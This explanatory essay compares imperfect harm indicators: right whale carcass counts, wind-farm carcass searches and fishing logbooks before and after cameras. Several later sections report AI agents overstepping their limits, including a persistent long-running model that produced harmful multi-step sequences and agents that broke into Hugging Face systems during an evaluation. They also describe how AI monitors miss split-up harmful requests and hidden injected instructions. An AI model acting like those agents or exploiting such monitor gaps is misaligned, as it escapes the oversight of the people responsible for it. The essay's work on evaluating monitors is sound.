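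A good track record doesn't protect against this. Suppose that for two years both causes rose and fell with the chatbot's traffic, always in a ratio of one to nine. The filter would have caught close to 13.5% of the harm every week, and its count would have correlated almost perfectly with the total. But the mix never changed in those two years, so they provide no evidence of what happens when it does, and neither would another two years like them. Cholesterol readings had a good record with statins but failed in a similar way for torcetrapib. The mix is most likely to change when a company releases a new version or fixes a particular problem, which is also when people check the indicator for improvement.

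### Counting dead right whales

The North Atlantic right whale, a species with fewer than 400 members, is probably the best-documented real case in which researchers could compare an indicator with a separate estimate of the harm. People kill these whales mainly by entangling them in fishing gear and hitting them with ships.

The obvious indicator is the number of carcasses and what pathologists find when they examine them. Between 2003 and 2018, pathologists attributed 38 of 44 deaths to human causes. But a carcass enters the count only if it floats or washes ashore and somebody finds it before it decays or scavengers eat it.

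Pace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic mortality of North Atlantic right whales*, compared the number of carcasses with an estimate of all deaths based on photographs of living whales. Researchers can recognise individual right whales by their natural markings, and the New England Aquarium keeps the records. The collection has kept growing, and Linden (2025), in *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024*, used more than 86,000 sightings of 761 whales.

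A whale that nobody photographs for a year may be dead, or observers may have missed it. The statistical model distinguishes between these by estimating both the chance that a whale survives the year and the chance that observers see a living whale. Whales that reappear after a gap show how often observers miss living ones. In Linden's version, observers see a typical male in about nine years out of ten, so a whale that stays missing for several years is very probably dead.

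The number of deaths then follows from simple bookkeeping:

deaths = whales this year − whales next year + new arrivals.

Linden's model estimates the population at 433.9 in 2017 and 390.5 in 2018 (the fractions come from averaging many simulations). There were no new calves in 2018, so the drop implies about 43 deaths. The method assumes that whales don't move away for good, which Pace and colleagues consider well supported because there is no sign of right whales living elsewhere in the North Atlantic. The model can count a death without a carcass, though it isn't completely independent of the carcasses, since it marks a whale as dead when somebody identifies its body.

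Between 1990 and 2017, carcasses accounted for only 36% of the estimated deaths. The rate also moved around:

| Period | Share of deaths that produced a known carcass |
|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | 17% |
| 1992–2009 | 43% |
| 2010–2017 | 29% |

In the first period, fewer surveys covered the areas that mattered. The later fall seems to have happened because the whales changed where they spent their time. NOAA Fisheries (2023), the US agency responsible for them, describes a shift in their habits around 2010. After that, it reports, surveys found fewer whales in the Bay of Fundy and the Great South Channel, and large numbers south of Martha's Vineyard and Nantucket. Pace and colleagues think carcasses became harder to find because whales were spending less time in the waters that people searched.

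A drop from 43% to 29% would cut the carcass count by a third if deaths stayed level, but deaths rose. Linden's estimates are between about 3 and 12 a year for the 2000s, then 29, 28 and 43 for 2015, 2016 and 2017.

Carcass counts were even less useful for tracking deaths from year to year. When Pace and colleagues used them to predict each year's estimated deaths, the predictions were barely better than assuming the same number of deaths every year. Knowing which of the three periods a year belonged to improved the predictions a great deal, and adding the carcass count didn't improve them further.

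### Causes of death in carcasses and in living whales

Multiplying the count by a correction factor for missed deaths would have corrected the total if carcasses had been a representative sample of deaths. US assessments do this for coastal bottlenose dolphins in California, multiplying the human-caused deaths seen in beached animals by four. But applying the same factor to every cause of death doesn't change each cause's share of the total, and for right whales those shares are doubtful.

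Pace and colleagues looked at 62 whales that officials had classed as seriously injured while alive and that later disappeared. They compared the causes of these injuries with the causes of death in 41 carcasses, leaving out calves.

| | Entanglement | Ship collision |
|---|---|---|
| Examined carcasses (41) | 20 (49%) | 21 (51%) |
| Living whales with serious injuries that disappeared (62) | 54 (87%) | 8 (13%) |

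If both groups came from the same mix, a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The likely explanation is that the two causes kill at different speeds. A ship can kill a healthy whale outright, and a body with plenty of fat tends to float. An entangled whale may starve for months, use up its fat and sink when it dies.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. Pace and colleagues tested part of it on 159 dead or probably dead whales whose condition observers had assessed within six months of the last sighting. They found no evidence that thin whales were less likely than fat ones to turn up as carcasses.

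The injured whales are not a fair sample of deaths either. A whale that dies on impact is never photographed as injured, and internal injuries from a collision may not be visible in a swimming animal. So the photographs probably understate the harm from ships, just as the carcasses probably understate the harm from fishing gear.

The formula from the start of the section helps show how much this matters. Suppose 100 whales die and people find 36 carcasses, with the same proportion of deaths from each cause as in the examined carcasses. About 18 of the 36 then died from entanglement and 18 from collisions. The detection rate for each cause depends on how the other 64 whales died.

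| Entanglement among the 64 unseen deaths | Entanglement among all 100 deaths | Detection rate, entanglement | Detection rate, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, as in the carcasses | 49 | 36% | 36% |
| 70% | 62 | 28% | 49% |
| 87%, as in the injured whales | 73 | 24% | 69% |

This rough calculation ignores all other causes of death, but it rules out reading the 87% as entanglement's share of all deaths. That would leave 13 deaths in 100 for collisions, and the carcasses alone account for 18.

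### Rules on fishing gear and ship speed

The uncertainty didn't affect whether governments should act. US regulators calculate how many deaths a year a marine mammal population can bear and still recover, and for right whales the figure is about 0.7, so even one carcass in a year exceeds the limit.

The choice of indicator did affect which threat to act on. *A management-focused population viability analysis for North Atlantic right whales* (Runge, Linden and colleagues, 2023) lists the options. Fisheries can use fewer vertical lines, weaker rope or gear that needs no standing line, or they can stay out of some areas, and ships can slow down. Someone going by the 41 carcasses would divide effort about equally between gear and ships, while someone going by the 62 injured whales would put nearly all of it into gear.

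The carcass count would also distort any later comparison of the rules. Using the last row of the table above, a speed limit that prevented ten deaths would lower the count by about seven, while a gear rule that prevented as many would lower it by two or three. A regulator who judged the rules by carcasses would think the speed limit nearly three times as effective, although both had saved the same number of whales.

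Later work has supported the emphasis on fishing gear without letting ships off. Linden, Runge and colleagues (2025), in *Update to a management-focused population viability analysis for North Atlantic right whales*, simulated the next hundred years and recorded how often the number of females that had already calved fell below 50. (They also corrected the 2023 analysis, which had used too high a birth rate.)

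| Scenario | Probability of falling below 50 such females |
|---|---|
| Conditions of 2019 continue | 98.8% |
| Ship-strike risk cut by 25% | 96.4% |
| Entanglement risk cut by 25% | 90.4% |
| Both cut by 25% | 76.6% |
| No ship strikes at all | 52.2% |
| No entanglement at all | 7.0% |

Removing entanglement does far more than removing ship strikes, although the near-even split in carcasses would suggest similar effects. The modest cuts are probably closer to what a rule can achieve, and at that level combining the two measures clearly works better than either alone.

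Canada introduced its main measures after years in which many wh
carcasses were found. The Government of Canada's *Report on the Progress of Recovery Strategy Implementation* (2025) describes them as responses to the mass deaths of 2017 and 2019 in the Gulf of St. Lawrence. By Linden's estimates, nearly 30 whales a year were already dying in 2015 and 2016.

Deaths have fallen since 2020, to about 5 to 11 a year. Linden, Runge and colleagues think new rules in both countries are a likely reason. The death rate for 2020 to 2022 matches a simulation in which severe entanglement injuries are 70% less common. But the researchers chose that scenario because it matched the observed deaths, and they expect that the risk from ships fell too, so the match can't be used to tell which rules worked. Serious injuries rose again in 2023 and 2024.

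### What remains unknown about the unseen deaths

The total number of deaths is now the better-known part. Linden's 95% interval for the worst year runs from 39 to 49 deaths. Even so, estimates for particular years can change. Pace and colleagues thought that searchers might have found nearly every whale that died in 2017, when Canada greatly increased its surveys and at least 17 whales were known to have died. Linden later estimated 43 deaths for that year, which would make the 17 known deaths about 40% of the total.

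The causes are much less certain. Linden, Hostetler and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying uncertainty in anthropogenic causes of injury and mortality*, combined the photographs, injuries and carcasses in one model. They found that severe entanglements became more common after 2013, and that ships injure whales less often than gear does but the injuries are more often fatal, so ship strikes remain a substantial cause of death. The model could not precisely estimate the share of ship-strike deaths in which a carcass is found, so the division of deaths between the two causes is also uncertain. That share is d_k for collisions, and nobody can measure it directly because undetected carcasses can't be counted.

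A year with no carcasses is weak evidence that no whales died. Coastal Review (2025) reported in October that researchers had logged no right whale deaths so far that year, after five in 2024. If five whales die and each has a 36% chance of being found, the chance of finding none is 0.64⁵, or about 11%. If the five were entangled, with a detection rate of 24%, the chance is about 25%.

### Which parts of an AI system researchers measure

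Unlike right whale researchers, AI researchers mostly don't have a second record to compare with the first. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) suggests where the gaps may be. The researchers collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers, all meant to check whether AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness or privacy, and sorted them by the part of the system they assess.

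| Part of the system | Share of the 791 measures |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 57.3% |
| Its output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 25.4% |
| Data and other input | 16.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures cover several parts. A quarter of the measures cover interaction, but about two thirds of those concern trust or transparency, for example whether users say they understand a decision. Measures that follow a problem from one part of the system to another are much rarer. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a model that performs well but leaves its users feeling unduly influenced. Such a model would score well on a test of its answers.

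Rismani and colleagues also distinguish a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm a person experiences. One measure in their collection records how often a model completes a sentence with something offensive. The offensive sentence is a hazard, and whether it hurts anyone depends on who reads it and in what situation. They found no case in the collection where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users experienced. Researchers therefore have no value for d_k in the formula for any of the hundreds of indicators.

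The review found no measures for violence that technology makes easier, or for political or cultural harm to society. No paper discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use and emissions over time. Cause B in the chatbot example would be hard to detect with such tools because it builds up gradually between a user and a chatbot.

The review's database search ended with papers from August 2023, so it includes little on measures for the newest chatbots, and it can't include those that companies use internally. It also counts measures rather than harm. If most harm came from model defects visible in single outputs, it would be sensible to concentrate on models and outputs. Coverage is uneven, but nobody has the figures to show how much harm occurs in the areas with few measures.

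### Single actions and whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, the limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for hours, days or even weeks. Safety controls for AI assistants often check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found that this was no longer enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

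A stricter check on single actions would not have solved the problem. If every step in a harmful sequence also occurs in ordinary work, checking steps individually cannot distinguish the two, and lowering the threshold only flags more of both. The first section describes a similar case, in which a chatbot agreed with a man's suspicions over forty exchanges but no single message contained anything forbidden.

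The change in the model probably mattered as much as the weakness of the check. According to OpenAI, earlier models tended to stop and go back to the user when they met an obstacle, while this one often kept going. A model that gives up early would rarely have caused harm that takes many steps, so a check that missed such harm would have seemed adequate. With a more persistent model, s_k for that cause grew while d_k stayed low.

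OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access. To test the new safeguards, it reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only low-severity cases, but it was evaluating its own system and gave no detection rates. The test cases were also failures that staff had already noticed, so the test can't show how well the monitor detects kinds of harm nobody has noticed yet. A monitor that reviews one task at a time could still miss harm that builds up over several tasks.

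### What a partial indicator is good for

The filter is still worth running because it catches 90% of cause A. When the number it catches from cause A falls from 90 to 45, dangerous conversations of that kind have halved, and the provider can divide 45 by 0.9 to get the correct total of 50. The provider can accurately report that explicit dangerous requests the chatbot met fell by 50%. The same filter's results for that week also show a 27% drop, but it would be false to label that as a drop in harmful conversations.

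The provider should report caught cases by cause, and next to each count give the detection rate for that cause and the date it was last measured. Even at a detection rate of 5%, a 20% rise in cases from cause B raises the weekly number caught by 20%, from 45 to 54. One week is too short to be sure of the rise, because a count of about 50 easily varies by seven from chance alone. After ten weeks at each level, the comparison is 450 against 540, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Confirming the rise takes longer if reviewers read only some of the flags, and the comparison works only if the detection rate for cause B stays the same.

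Right whale carcasses are poor evidence of how many whales died in a given year, but a pathologist can find a collision injury in one that no photograph of a living whale would show. The 2024 model needed both carcass and photographic records because each covers some of what the other misses. Incident databases favour dramatic events, but they could similarly be useful for studying those events.

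Sorting by cause doesn't help with a cause that the indicator never detects. The count for that cause will be zero however much harm it does, so an accurate report would list it as "not measured".

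## Measuring what a search misses at wind farms

Researchers at wind farms put out dead birds and bats and count how many the searchers find, which lets them measure the detection rate. Whale researchers have to infer theirs because nobody runs the same test with dead whales in the Atlantic. Regulators had hoped to learn the risk by counting the live animals at a site before anyone built turbines there.

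### Forecasting deaths from live animals

The surveys rest on the assumption that turbines kill more birds where more birds fly. In *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues tested this assumption near Tarifa, on a major migration route in southern Spain. They found no earlier study that compared forecasts from such surveys with recorded deaths, although several countries use these forecasts to accept or reject wind farms.

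In 1999 and 2000, observers spent more than 7,000 hours counting birds at 53 proposed sites. The authorities approved 20 sites that looked relatively safe. Once those wind farms were running, trained searchers looked for dead birds under every turbine every day.

| Birds counted per hour before construction | Share of the variation in deaths explained, 20 wind farms |
|---|---|
| All birds | 0.04% |
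| Birds of prey | 4%, in the wrong direction |
| Griffon vultures | 14% |
| Kestrels | 14% |

None of these relationships was statistically significant. Counting only birds that flew at the height of the blades did not help.

If the authorities approved only the safer sites, the high risk scores would be missing from the data, which would make the surveys look less predictive than they were. Ferrer and colleagues reply that the approved farms killed 1.33 birds per turbine per year, one of the highest rates on record. The surveys therefore failed to pick out harmless sites, but the rejected sites might have been even worse. Twenty farms are also too few to rule out a modest relationship between predicted risk and deaths. The rank correlation for all birds was −0.12, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.35.

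Bat surveys record echolocation calls with microphones. An early comparison of 12 sites found no significant relationship between calls and later deaths, but the research groups had used different methods. The American Wind Wildlife Institute's *Bat Activity Rates Do Not Predict Bat Fatality Rates* (2020) summarises a larger test with data from 52 facilities in the United States and southern Alberta, most of them studied by one team with standard methods. Calls recorded near the ground before construction explained 3.7% of the variation in deaths, an amount chance could produce. Calls recorded 30 to 50 metres up, closer to the blades, predicted deaths no better.

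The recordings show when bats are at risk, because calls and deaths both peak in the fall. An operator can use this to decide when to stop the blades. But the recordings don't show which of two sites will kill more bats, which a developer needs to know when choosing between them.

### Why the surveys failed

One explanation is that turbines attract bats, so a survey done before construction misses the bats that come later. Activity rose at all four facilities that had recordings from before and after construction, from an average of 1.9 bat passes per microphone per night to 4.8. The increase suggests attraction, but four sites without a comparison group can't establish the cause.

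Attraction is probably not the full explanation either. If it were, recordings made at working turbines should predict deaths, because they include any bats that the turbines attracted. The same researchers checked 25 studies of operating facilities and found at most a weak relationship between recorded activity and deaths. However, Furey, Tu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scientific Reports* that activity during operation correlates strongly with deaths, so the relationship is still in dispute.

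Part of the disagreement may come from how close to the collision people measure. *Relating Bat Passage Rates to Wind Turbine Fatalities* describes a study in which researchers counted bats flying through the space the blades sweep and used dogs to search for carcasses the next morning. Passages were four times as frequent at turbines where the dogs found freshly killed bats. An indicator this close to the harm seems to work much better, but nobody can measure it before the turbine is built.

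The microphones may also miss the bats that die. At one wind farm in Wyoming, hoary bats made up 88% of the carcasses but only 8% of the recordings. Researchers in California who filmed hoary bats in infrared found that microphones picked up calls on only about half of the flights. At a site like the one in Wyoming, the total number of calls mostly measures species that the turbines seldom kill.

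For birds, Ferrer and colleagues blame the scale of the surveys. Birds follow air currents that depend on the terrain, so one turbine on a ridge can be dangerous while its neighbours are fairly safe. The surveys covered whole sites because the developers had not yet decided where each turbine would stand. Deaths of birds of prey did vary about twice as much between turbines on the same farm as between farms. But some of that variation must be chance, because the 252 turbines killed about 124 birds of prey a year, or one per turbine every two years. With numbers that small, even identical turbines would have quite different records.

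### Correcting a carcass count

Once the turbines are running, people can look for the harm itself, but a carcass count is still an indicator. The *GenEst User Guide* warns that raw counts can't be compared between places or years, because the share of carcasses that searchers detect may differ. Ferrer and colleagues used raw counts. They did not test how fast carcasses disappear, because searches were daily and they were interested in birds the size of a pigeon or larger.

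GenEst, short for "generalized estimator", is software from the US Geological Survey that corrects such counts. Simonis, Dalthorp and colleagues (2018), in *GenEst User Guide*, define the quantities it needs, which come down to three:

1. *Searcher efficiency* is the chance that searchers find a carcass that is there. Researchers plant a known number of carcasses and record how many the searchers find.
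2. *Persistence* is the chance that a carcass is still there when the searchers arrive. Researchers plant carcasses and record how long they last before scavengers take them.
3. *The searched share* is the proportion of carcasses that land where people look. It depends on how many turbines they visit and how much of the ground around each one they cover.

Suppose searchers find 50% of the carcasses present, 40% of carcasses last until the search, and 60% land in the searched area. The detection rate is then

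g = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12.

If searchers find 12 carcasses, the estimated number of deaths is 12/0.12 = 100.

*GenEst Statistical Models* (Dalthorp, Madsen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each animal killed has an independent probability g of being found. If M animals die, the number found, X, follows a binomial distribution, and X/g is an unbiased estimate of M, though it can be far off. With 12 carcasses found and a detection rate of exactly 0.12, the estimate is 100 deaths, but the 95% interval runs from about 55 to 170.

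The detection rate is uncertain too. If the 50% comes from a trial in which searchers found 10 of 20 planted carcasses, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. That range alone would put the estimate anywhere between 69 and 184 deaths. GenEst combines both kinds of uncertainty by simulating the estimate many times.

It also estimates deaths separately for each kind of carcass, which avoids the problem that the whale counts had. Suppose the 12 carcasses are eight large birds, with a detection rate of 40%, and four bats, with a detection rate of 5%. The estimate is 8/0.4 + 4/0.05 = 20 + 80 = 100 deaths. Bats make up four fifths of the estimated deaths, though they are only a third of the carcasses. If searchers find eight birds and eight bats the next year, the estimate is 180 deaths. Applying the first year's overall detection rate of 12% to all 16 carcasses would give 133.

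### Repeated searches and other assumptions

Searchers who miss a carcass once may well miss it again, perhaps because it lies in tall grass. GenEst allows for this with a factor k, which multiplies the chance of finding a carcass at each further search. If the chance is 50% on the first search and k is 0.6, it falls to 30%, 18% and 11% on the next three. A carcass that stays in place through all four searches has a 74% chance of being found, compared with 94% if each search had an independent 50% chance.

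The date of death also affects the chance that searchers find a carcass. If monitoring ends in October, a bat killed in April may lie there through many searches, while one killed in the last week is there for only one or two. The date is unknown, so GenEst estimates the likely dates from when searchers found the carcass, on the assumption that animals die at a steady rate in the weeks before a find. Dalthorp and colleagues expect this assumption to cause little bias in the estimated total, even if the rate changes abruptly. They also assume that every carcass in the count arrived after monitoring began, which operators can ensure by clearing the site of carcasses first.

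The assumption most likely to cause errors is that the planted carcasses resemble the real ones. If researchers plant brown quail on a gravel road and the turbines mostly kill small bats that fall into crops, the measured detection rate will be too high and the estimated number of deaths too low, however many quail trials they run.

### What a count of zero means

The formula fails when searchers find nothing. Because 0/g is zero whatever the detection rate, a thorough search and a poor one give the same estimate. The US Geological Survey has a separate model, called Evidence of Absence, for very small counts.

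The basic calculation is the same as for a year without whale carcasses. At a detection rate of 0.12, the chance of finding nothing after M deaths is (1 − 0.12)^M, or 0.88^M. This is 5.3% for 23 deaths and 4.7% for 24. Finding nothing is therefore compatible with up to 23 deaths at the 5% level.

| Detection rate | Most deaths compatible with finding none (5% level) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 30% | 8 |
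| 12% | 23 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |

When a search finds no dead birds and the detection rate is low, the upper limit on deaths is roughly 3 divided by the rate. This limit is not an estimate of how many birds died. If similar wind farms nearby kill two birds of a species a year, few people would conclude from a count of zero that this one killed 23. But if an operator reports "no deaths found" without a detection rate, readers can't calculate a limit.

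Repeated zeros lower the yearly limit. If searchers find nothing for three years at the same 12% rate, the limit of 23 deaths applies to all three years together, an average of fewer than eight a year.

### Planted cases for AI monitors

In AI monitoring, the equivalent of a planted carcass is a known harmful conversation or task record that someone gives to a monitor along with harmless ones. The share of these planted cases that the monitor flags is its searcher efficiency. The other two factors also have equivalents, because operators may have deleted some records and may monitor only part of the traffic. A monitor that flags 80% of planted cases but reads only 60% of conversations detects 48% of harmful conversations, provided harm is equally common in the conversations it doesn't read.

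In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built a set of about 6,200 such cases. Each is a transcript of an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. In some of the harmful transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one at a time. In others, the agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads, such as an email. The set also includes harmless tasks and transcripts in which the agent refuses.

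They tested 17 monitor configurations and measured how well each separated harmful from harmless transcripts. Their score is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split-up requests and 0.99 on hidden instructions, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on hidden instructions. As with birds and bats, a single overall detection rate would hide this difference.

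Pramod and colleagues also recorded when each monitor first raised an alarm. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the harmful goal. Every monitor did poorly by this standard on split-up requests. A late alarm can't prevent harm, since nobody can take back stolen data, but it could still be used to count cases.

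Their detection rates would not transfer directly to a working product. They let a monitor raise false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. For the chatbot with a million conversations a week, that would mean about 100,000 false alarms a week, compared with the 1,865 its filter raises now. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also catch less harm. Real cases may also look different from the transcripts, as a bat in a wheat field looks different from a quail on gravel, because a single language model wrote the agent's side.

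### Replaying past incidents

Developers can avoid artificial cases by testing a monitor on failures that really happened, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In the replay with its long-running model, described earlier, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before. According to a footnote, the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way when OpenAI reran a situation, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. Wind farm trials use a known number of planted carcasses, but here the number of harmful actions available to catch could change from run to run. Without that number, readers can't convert "considerably more" into a detection rate.

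OpenAI also reports that it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. If the monitoring catches half of such events, a count of zero is compatible with up to four of them. If it catches 12%, zero is compatible with up to 23. OpenAI has published no figure that would show which detection rate is closer to the truth.

The other replay followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a security evaluation. OpenAI had run the evaluation without auto-review, a safeguard in its coding product that has a second model check an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. Afterwards, it ran auto-review on a set of rollouts from the incident, each the record of one agent's attempt at a task. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026)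 states that auto-review would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout". OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how many rollouts it tested or how many actions auto-review missed.

Catching most actions could be very good or inadequate, depending on how the misses are distributed. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of dangerous actions and an attack takes five. If the misses are independent, the monitor misses the entire attack about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But an action that looks harmless to the monitor once will probably look harmless again, just as a carcass missed in tall grass will probably be missed on the next search, so an attack made up of such actions could go unnoticed much more often. Auto-review caught most actions in each tested rollout, which is some reassurance because it means that no rollout escaped it completely.

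A recorded attack also can't show how the agents would have responded to the safeguard. If auto-review had blocked an action, the agents might have given up or looked for another way. OpenAI's long-running model had often kept trying when it met an obstacle, so replaying a recorded attack may overstate what the safeguard would have prevented.

### Harms that nobody thought to plant

Planted cases measure the detection rate only for the kinds of harm that someone plants. If the chatbot's provider planted only explicit dangerous requests, it would find a detection rate of 90%. It would then divide its 135 caught conversations by 0.9 and report 150 harmful conversations a week, when there are 1,000. Planting ten times as many of these requests would make the 90% more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

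If the provider also planted conversations in which the chatbot gradually reinforces a false belief, it would discover the 5% detection rate for those. Reviewers could then sort the caught conversations by cause, and the corrected total of 90/0.9 + 45/0.05 = 1,000 would be right. But to plant those conversations, someone would first have to know about that kind of harm or imagine it.

Replays have the same limit, because a developer can replay only incidents it has noticed. OpenAI reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, hindsight helped it get better at finding that type of behaviour in old records. This raises the detection rate for harms like those already found, but not necessarily for other kinds.

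Pramod and colleagues expect results on their own benchmark to overestimate actual safety, because nobody can list every harmful goal in advance and real attackers can be more inventive than a fixed set of transcripts. Developers can reduce the problem by testing a monitor on kinds of harm that they did not use when building it. A large drop, like the fall to 0.52 on hidden instructions, would be a reason not to assume that the monitor handles unfamiliar cases. Even if the drop were encouragingly small, the test would include only harms that someone had thought of. To find the others, people have to read cases that nobody selected for resembling a known harm, which is the purpose of a random audit.

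## Logs and reports kept by the monitored party

A test with planted cases works because the tester knows how many there are to find. Most logs can't be checked this way. Often only the people keeping the log know what happened, and they may prefer not to write everything down.

Fishing crews keep logbooks that governments use to manage fisheries. Their licences often require them to record what they keep, what they throw back and which protected animals they catch. A logbook can mislead if the crew leaves things out, and even a complete and honest one can mislead if scientists use it to measure something it doesn't record, such as how many fish are left in the sea. Cameras and audits can reduce omissions, but they don't prevent scientists from misreading an accurate logbook.

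### Cameras on Australian fishing boats

Australia's fisheries authority introduced cameras in several fisheries from 1 July 2015. Reviewers on shore aim to check a tenth of each boat's hauls against its logbook, and the authority gives the crews feedback. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compares logbooks from the first two years of camera monitoring with those from the six years before. It covers a tuna and swordfish fishery off the east coast, where boats set long lines of baited hooks, and a shark fishery in Bass Strait that uses gillnets. The comparison includes only boats that fished in all eight years, so that boats coming and going wouldn't distort it. This left 28 of 66 boats in the tuna fishery and 16 of 59 in the shark fishery.

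The logbooks of the tuna boats changed as follows.

| Animals recorded per 1,000 hooks | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Target fish, kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish, thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Other saleable fish, thrown back | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Unwanted fish, thrown back | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Sea turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |

After cameras were installed, recorded discards roughly doubled, recorded turtles rose sixfold and recorded seabirds rose ninefold, while the recorded number of target fish kept hardly changed. Officials already verified the kept catch when a boat landed it, so crews had little to gain from misreporting it. What went over the side was harder to verify, and before the cameras the authority relied on observers who sailed on some trips, which was expensive. The seabird figure is imprecise because the birds are rare. The 99% interval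 for the camera years runs from 0.001 to 0.01, or from less than twice to about 17 times the earlier average.

On the gillnet boats, the number of dolphins recorded per 1,000 metres of net rose from 0.0002 to 0.0022, and the number of seals and sea lions rose from 0.0001 to 0.0012. Recorded discards of gummy shark, the target species, also rose, but those of other fish did not rise significantly. Emery and colleagues suggest this was because managers had told these crews that the cameras were mainly about dolphins and sea lions, and had said six months in that they would tolerate incomplete records of discards. If so, crews improved the entries they expected managers to care about.

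### Whether the catches themselves changed

The boats may simply have caught more seabirds and turtles after 2015, which a before-and-after comparison can't rule out. Emery and colleagues think this unlikely, because landings stayed level, the boats kept fishing in much the same places, and many kinds of animal would have had to become more common in the same two years. Seabirds, turtles and dolphins also breed too slowly for their numbers to jump. There was also earlier evidence of omissions from an Australian sardine fishery, where crews had reported only 1.9% of the dolphin deaths that observers on board recorded.

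A trial in New Zealand tested the rival explanation, that there were simply more birds, more directly because some boats had cameras and others did not. More birds should have meant more captures on both groups of boats. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020), in *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, analysed nine years of reports from boats fishing for snapper with longlines. On the boats in the trial, reported seabird captures rose from 0.0044 to 0.0089 per 1,000 hooks. After allowing for differences between years, seasons and boats, they still found that crews reported more birds when they had a camera, 1.6 times as many in an analysis of the trial boats and 2.2 times as many in an analysis of the whole fleet. Boats joined voluntarily, so they may not be typical, but a rise in bird numbers is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

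New Zealand later began installing cameras across much of its fleet. By April 2024, crews were reporting 3.5 times as many albatross interactions and 6.8 times as many dolphin captures as between 2018 and the cameras' arrival, according to Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024). Reported fish discards rose 46%, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2024). These simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than the trial, but reports again rose much more for protected animals than for fish.

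In Palau, cameras seem to have made no difference to the logbooks. Gilman, Schneiter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Fisheries-dependent Data Derived from Electronic Monitoring, Logbook and Port Sampling*, found catch rates about ten times as high in the camera data as in the logbooks, and logbooks from boats with cameras were no fuller than the rest. Emery and colleagues point out that the Palau pilot had no random audit and gave crews no feedback. A crew has little reason to keep a fuller logbook if nobody checks it against the recording, but the comparison with Palau involves different fleets and countries, so it can't prove that the audit made the difference.

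The increases also give a rough idea of how incomplete the old logbooks were. Using the central estimates and assuming the real catch rate stayed the same, the earlier entries covered at most 0.0006/0.0054, or about 11%, of the seabirds caught, and less if crews still miss some. A reader who took the entries as a count of harm would instead conclude that the boats became nine times as dangerous to seabirds once they carried cameras.

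### What the cameras miss

The camera record also has gaps. In *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*, Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2023) compared camera and logbook records haul by haul over the first five years of camera monitoring in the tuna fishery. For most of the main commercial species, the counts of kept fish differed by less than 15% of the average catch. The counts of discarded fish agreed much less well, and for several species the crews recorded more discards than the camera reviewers did.

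Part of the reason is that crews often release fish without bringing them on board, so a reviewer can see that a fish is a tuna but not which kind. When the researchers grouped all tunas together, the cameras showed more discards than the logbooks. For sharks, the logbooks still showed more discards after grouping, probably because crews cut sharks loose, or the sharks drop off the line, before they come into view. Anyone who treated the footage as correct would therefore undercount sharks and might accuse an honest crew of inventing them.

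For seabirds, neither the logbook counts nor the camera counts were consistently higher, which suggests that logbooks in this fishery had become about as complete as the footage. But the fleet average hid large differences between boats. A small number persistently left out discards and unwanted catch, and some recorded no discarded tuna or billfish even though the cameras had filmed them. The 2023 evaluation recommends dealing with those boats individually and, for some analyses, excluding their logbooks or correcting them with the camera data.

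### Northern cod

Canada closed the commercial fishery for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. Yet offshore trawlers had kept catching cod at a high rate almost to the end, and scientists had used that rate to estimate how many fish were left.

The rate is called *catch per unit of effort*, for example the weight of fish caught per hour of trawling. If boats fished at random places, halving the stock would halve the catch rate. But skippers look for fish, and when cod become scarce, they go where cod are still plentiful. Fisheries scientists describe the result with a simple formula. If U is the catch rate and N the number of fish in the stock, then

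U = qN^b,

where q is a constant that depends on the boats and their gear. When b is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock. When b is between 0 and 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, which scientists call hyperstability.

| b | Fall in catch rate if the stock falls by 50% | Fall in catch rate if the stock falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 80% |
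| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 50% |

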